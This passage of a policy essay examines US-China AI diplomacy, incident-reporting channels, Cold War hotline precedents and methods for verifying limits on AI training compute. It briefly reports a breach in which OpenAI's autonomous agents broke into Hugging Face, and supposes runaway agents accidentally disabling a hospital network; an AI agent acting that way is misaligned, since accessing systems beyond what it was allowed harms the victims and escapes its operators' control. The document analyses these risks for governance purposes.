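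Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most sceptical reply. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that it will change the world over decades. In their view, control does not depend on a scientific breakthrough, because organisations can limit what a system may access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as they do with other dangerous technology. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches a similar practical conclusion about the July breach. It says the speed and autonomy were new but the methods were familiar, and recommends long-established precautions such as isolating risky programs and limiting access.

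This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the incidents prove that control is impossible, because people chose to weaken the safeguards and better ones might have prevented the breach. It is less convincing as a prediction that AI will stay under human direction, because OpenAI had more money and expertise than almost any other organisation and still failed to apply those precautions properly. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on developers and armed forces taking the time to apply them properly, and a government that believes its rival is only seven months behind may decide it doesn't have the time.

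## What can rivals agree on, and could they check it?

The United States and China have agreed to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of dangerous incidents. They have not agreed to limit what AI anyone may build. If they did, each could probably catch a very large violation today but might miss a small one.

### What the two governments have put in writing

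The oldest and narrowest agreement dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment. It does not cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, so a president could still end up approving whatever the software recommended. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two sides to agree on red lines instead.

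American and Chinese officials had held their first government talks on AI in Geneva six months earlier. The talks produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus, but the newsletter aisafetychina credits them with leading to the nuclear agreement. It also reports that the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

Trump and Xi restarted the talks in May 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a limited aim of keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists (Semafor).

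The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Both governments announced the results after Xi's visit to Washington that month. The White House called the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue". The two texts are otherwise nearly the same (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House text does not define an incident. The summary in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) does not define one either.

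Because the AI talks run alongside the trade talks, they have senior officials and regular meetings, but a quarrel over tariffs could stop them. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times.

### Did the November round take place?

The US and Chinese governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round of their AI dialogue, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month, so it was evidently separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is uncertain whether the round went ahead or produced anything.

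The plans for the November dialogue were more specific than the September texts. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described a longer agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The governments would first agree on what counts as a serious risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one.

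The account also called for more countries to be involved in AI governance. The two governments differ most openly on this point. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The evidence for the unwritten understanding on military AI reached in Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who described it in two ways in the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version was that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second was that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

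These are very different commitments. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, that would break the first version but not the second, since a person launched the operation. Armed forces could accept the second version without giving up any weapon they now have.

Xi's published words are more general. He told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent called the understanding one of the trip's main achievements, so he had reason to make it sound firm. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations.

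The understanding is therefore best seen as a statement of intent. A written text would be better, even without inspections, because officers and diplomats could cite it.

### What an incident channel needs

A government can report an incident only if it knows about it. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, and five days later OpenAI said publicly that its own agents were responsible. If Washington did not know this in the meantime, a line to Beijing would have been little use. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who specialises in China, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

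Some of these rules exist. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But they report to California, which does not conduct foreign policy. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators one to four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. An agent that broke into a Chinese company would probably trigger the Chinese rules, though they were not written for runaway agents.

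The two governments also have to agree on a threshold. Triolo suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. With a low threshold, officials would face dozens of minor cases a year, but with a high one the warning might arrive after the damage. To reduce this problem, the governments could discuss minor cases at scheduled meetings and use the channel only when an agent had crossed into the other country or threatened something vital.

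A channel between rival governments for AI incidents needs named, competent technical staff on duty at all hours, with a quick route to the leaders. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance that it was launching a research rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the case from which he could order a nuclear strike. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that communication should reach both leaders quickly if an AI incident affected nuclear command systems.

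Finally, the channel has to protect secrets. A full account of an incident could reveal how a model works, which flaws it exploited and how the victim's network is built. But in the first few hours, the other side mainly needs to know which systems are affected, which addresses the agents are using and how to stop them.

Sending those details would also make it more believable that the attack was an accident. Suppose the victim thinks a deliberate attack nine times as likely as an accident, and that a deliberate attacker would be only a third as likely to send instructions that really stopped the agents. Receiving such instructions would change the odds to

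$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{3} = 3 \text{ to } 1$$

The victim would still be suspicious, but much less so, and the attack would be over.

### A poor copy of the 1963 hotline

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that commentators have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The original link connected teleprinters, not telephones, in Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963 because some messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken many hours to arrive. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think, and operators tested the line every hour.

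The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

Johnson could explain the aircraft because he had sent them, but in an AI incident a president might have to explain something that neither he nor the company responsible yet understood. A closer model is the two countries' 1971 agreement, which required each to tell the other at once about an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion.

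A line also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023 the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and Beijing refused. The two militaries have a forum for discussing dangerous encounters at sea and in the air, which met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). But China had suspended it from August 2022 until 2024 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. If Beijing or Washington could suspend an AI channel in the same way, it might be unavailable in a crisis that required it.

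### How to check a limit on AI

Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. It doesn't have to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, an American arms-control negotiator, said in the 1980s that verification was good enough if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator any benefit.

Suppose the two governments banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. These are the main ways to check:

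| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that disappear or collect in one place | How many chips each company owns, and where | Some sales records exist, but no shared register |
| Data-centre inspections | Undeclared chips and unusual power use at a known site | Customers, site layout, possibly military work | Basic checks are possible now, but there are no agreed procedures |
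| Monitoring on chips | A chip's location and perhaps what it is computing | Workloads, and possibly a way in for spies | Location checks exist; checks on workloads are experimental |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, better algorithms, intentions | Company secrets and the informant | Some legal protection in the United States, very little in China |
| Intelligence | Construction, power lines, chip shipments, sometimes plans | Spies and methods, if a government publishes its evidence | In use now |

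A register has to be nearly complete. If it listed a million chips but missed another 10,000, and each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the hidden chips would reach the limit in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 289 \text{ days}$$

That would leave most of a year to find the hidden chips, or 58 days if there were 50,000 of them. Smuggling makes this a serious problem, since nobody knows how many chips China already has, and Chinese companies couldn't register banned chips without admitting they had bought them. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in North Korea in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had not declared all its plutonium.

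Inspectors could easily find the largest sites by their power use. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips draw 200 megawatts, but 10,000 draw only 20, which a factory could plausibly use. Telling training from ordinary use inside a site is harder. The first stage of training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data constantly, which shows up in network traffic. Later stages, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the good ones, look more like serving customers.

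American companies would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into data centres that also do work for the Pentagon. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a partial solution. For 13 years, American inspectors worked at the gates of a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors at the gates of an American one. They checked what came out without touring the production lines. AI inspectors could similarly measure power and data traffic at the edge of a site without reading anyone's code.

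Monitoring on the chips themselves could eventually do more. The simplest kind checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing would reply too slowly to pass for one in Singapore. But the test can't show whether a chip in the right place is doing forbidden work.

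In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed making chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would collect these records from a random sample, and the owner would have to show which training run had produced them. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's registered chips, the number of chips the inspectors would need to sample for a 95% chance of including at least one is

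$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298$$

Three hundred chips is very few, but each government would have to believe that the chips kept accurate records and did nothing else. Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in 2025, and Washington probably wouldn't trust a monitoring system built into Huawei's chips. The two countries would probably need a design that both could take apart and test, and then years to replace the chips already in use.

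Insiders can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its true scale from defectors, but the first of them, the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 17 years after the treaty opened for signature, so relying on defectors is risky. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers at AI companies, but a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret project would risk a long prison sentence.

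Intelligence agencies did most of the verification for the first nuclear arms limits, in 1972, using satellites that could count missile silos. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites can also count data centres, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing.

These methods would work better together than separately. If each of the five had a 30% chance of revealing a violation, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is

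$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

Verification methods would not be fully independent, because a state that hid one site well would probably defeat several of them at once. Still, leaders could accept imperfect checks if they saw the race as very dangerous. Even a moderate chance of exposure might deter a government that valued the agreement.

### What one state can show alone

A state can sometimes reassure its rivals without an agreement. Patell and Guest think modest reassurance may be enough. Where it is, a promise reassures rivals more than a speech does if they can see whether it is kept, or if breaking it would hurt the state that made it. For example, the United States could write human control over nuclear decisions into law, or let foreign experts watch some of its safety tests. It could also divide control of its most powerful systems among several institutions, so that no president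 could turn them against another country alone.

Rivals have sometimes matched a country's unilateral arms cuts, but not always. In September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty or inspections. But after Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union expanded its own programme. Gorbachev wanted better relations and could no longer afford the competition, whereas the Soviet leaders of the 1970s saw an opportunity to gain an advantage.

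The safest steps a state can take alone on AI are those it would not regret if its rival did not do the same. Keeping nuclear weapons under human control is one, because no country becomes safer by letting software start a nuclear war. Halting frontier training alone is riskier, because a rival that kept going might overtake the state that stopped.

### Why the chance may not last

A limit on AI is easiest to check while dangerous models need enormous numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips and 20 megawatts to train today would take

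$$\frac{10{,}000}{3^4} \approx 120 \text{ chips}$$

and a quarter of a megawatt in four years, with no improvement in the chips. A large supermarket uses about as much electricity. Inspectors would have almost no chance of finding such a run from outside, and every chip sold without a record makes the task harder.

The problem is less severe for a limit on the most capable models. The most capable model of 2030 may well need more chips than today's, so governments could still see the largest projects. But they would lose the ability to keep others from acquiring today's dangerous capabilities.

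Monitoring technology is getting better, but if governments wait for reliable on-chip checks, some of what they want to limit might by then be too small to find. That is a good reason to start registering chips now, before anyone has agreed on a limit.

### Would a close competitor accept limits?

Sceptics think talks on limits will fail because China still hopes to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow (VOA). China would dislike a freeze because it would preserve the American lead, and Americans would dislike a badly monitored one even more because China could use it to catch up. Inspections and exchanges between experts could also let Chinese visitors learn how American laboratories work.

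Japan once accepted an arms limit as the weaker power and later abandoned it. In a 1922 treaty, it agreed to keep three battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and then built the largest battleships in the world. But the treaty had slowed an expensive naval race for more than a decade, which is a long time in AI development.

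China would need something in return for accepting a limit. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States should consider loosening chip controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the talks to an exchange of technical practice and leave out export controls. Their approach is more realistic for now, because neither government seems willing to make the larger bargain. If that changes, it would be safer for Washington to offer rented computing power than chips, because an American supplier can cut off a customer that breaks an agreement but cannot take back a chip that is already in China.

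The sceptics have a strong case against limits on training, but a much weaker one against cooperation on accidents. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital network, China would suffer the damage, and the United States might face retaliation if Beijing mistook the accident for deliberate escalation. Tsinghua CISS warns that such a mistake could easily happen. Either country could warn the other about an accident without falling behind in AI.

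Sharing safety methods can also serve a state's own interests. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about the locks that prevented unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would install its own. The United States was safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a missile. AI safety methods are harder to share without strengthening a rival, because a technique that makes an agent follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product and weapon. Tests for dangerous behaviour and procedures for shutting down runaway agents would be easier to share, since they add less to a model's capabilities.
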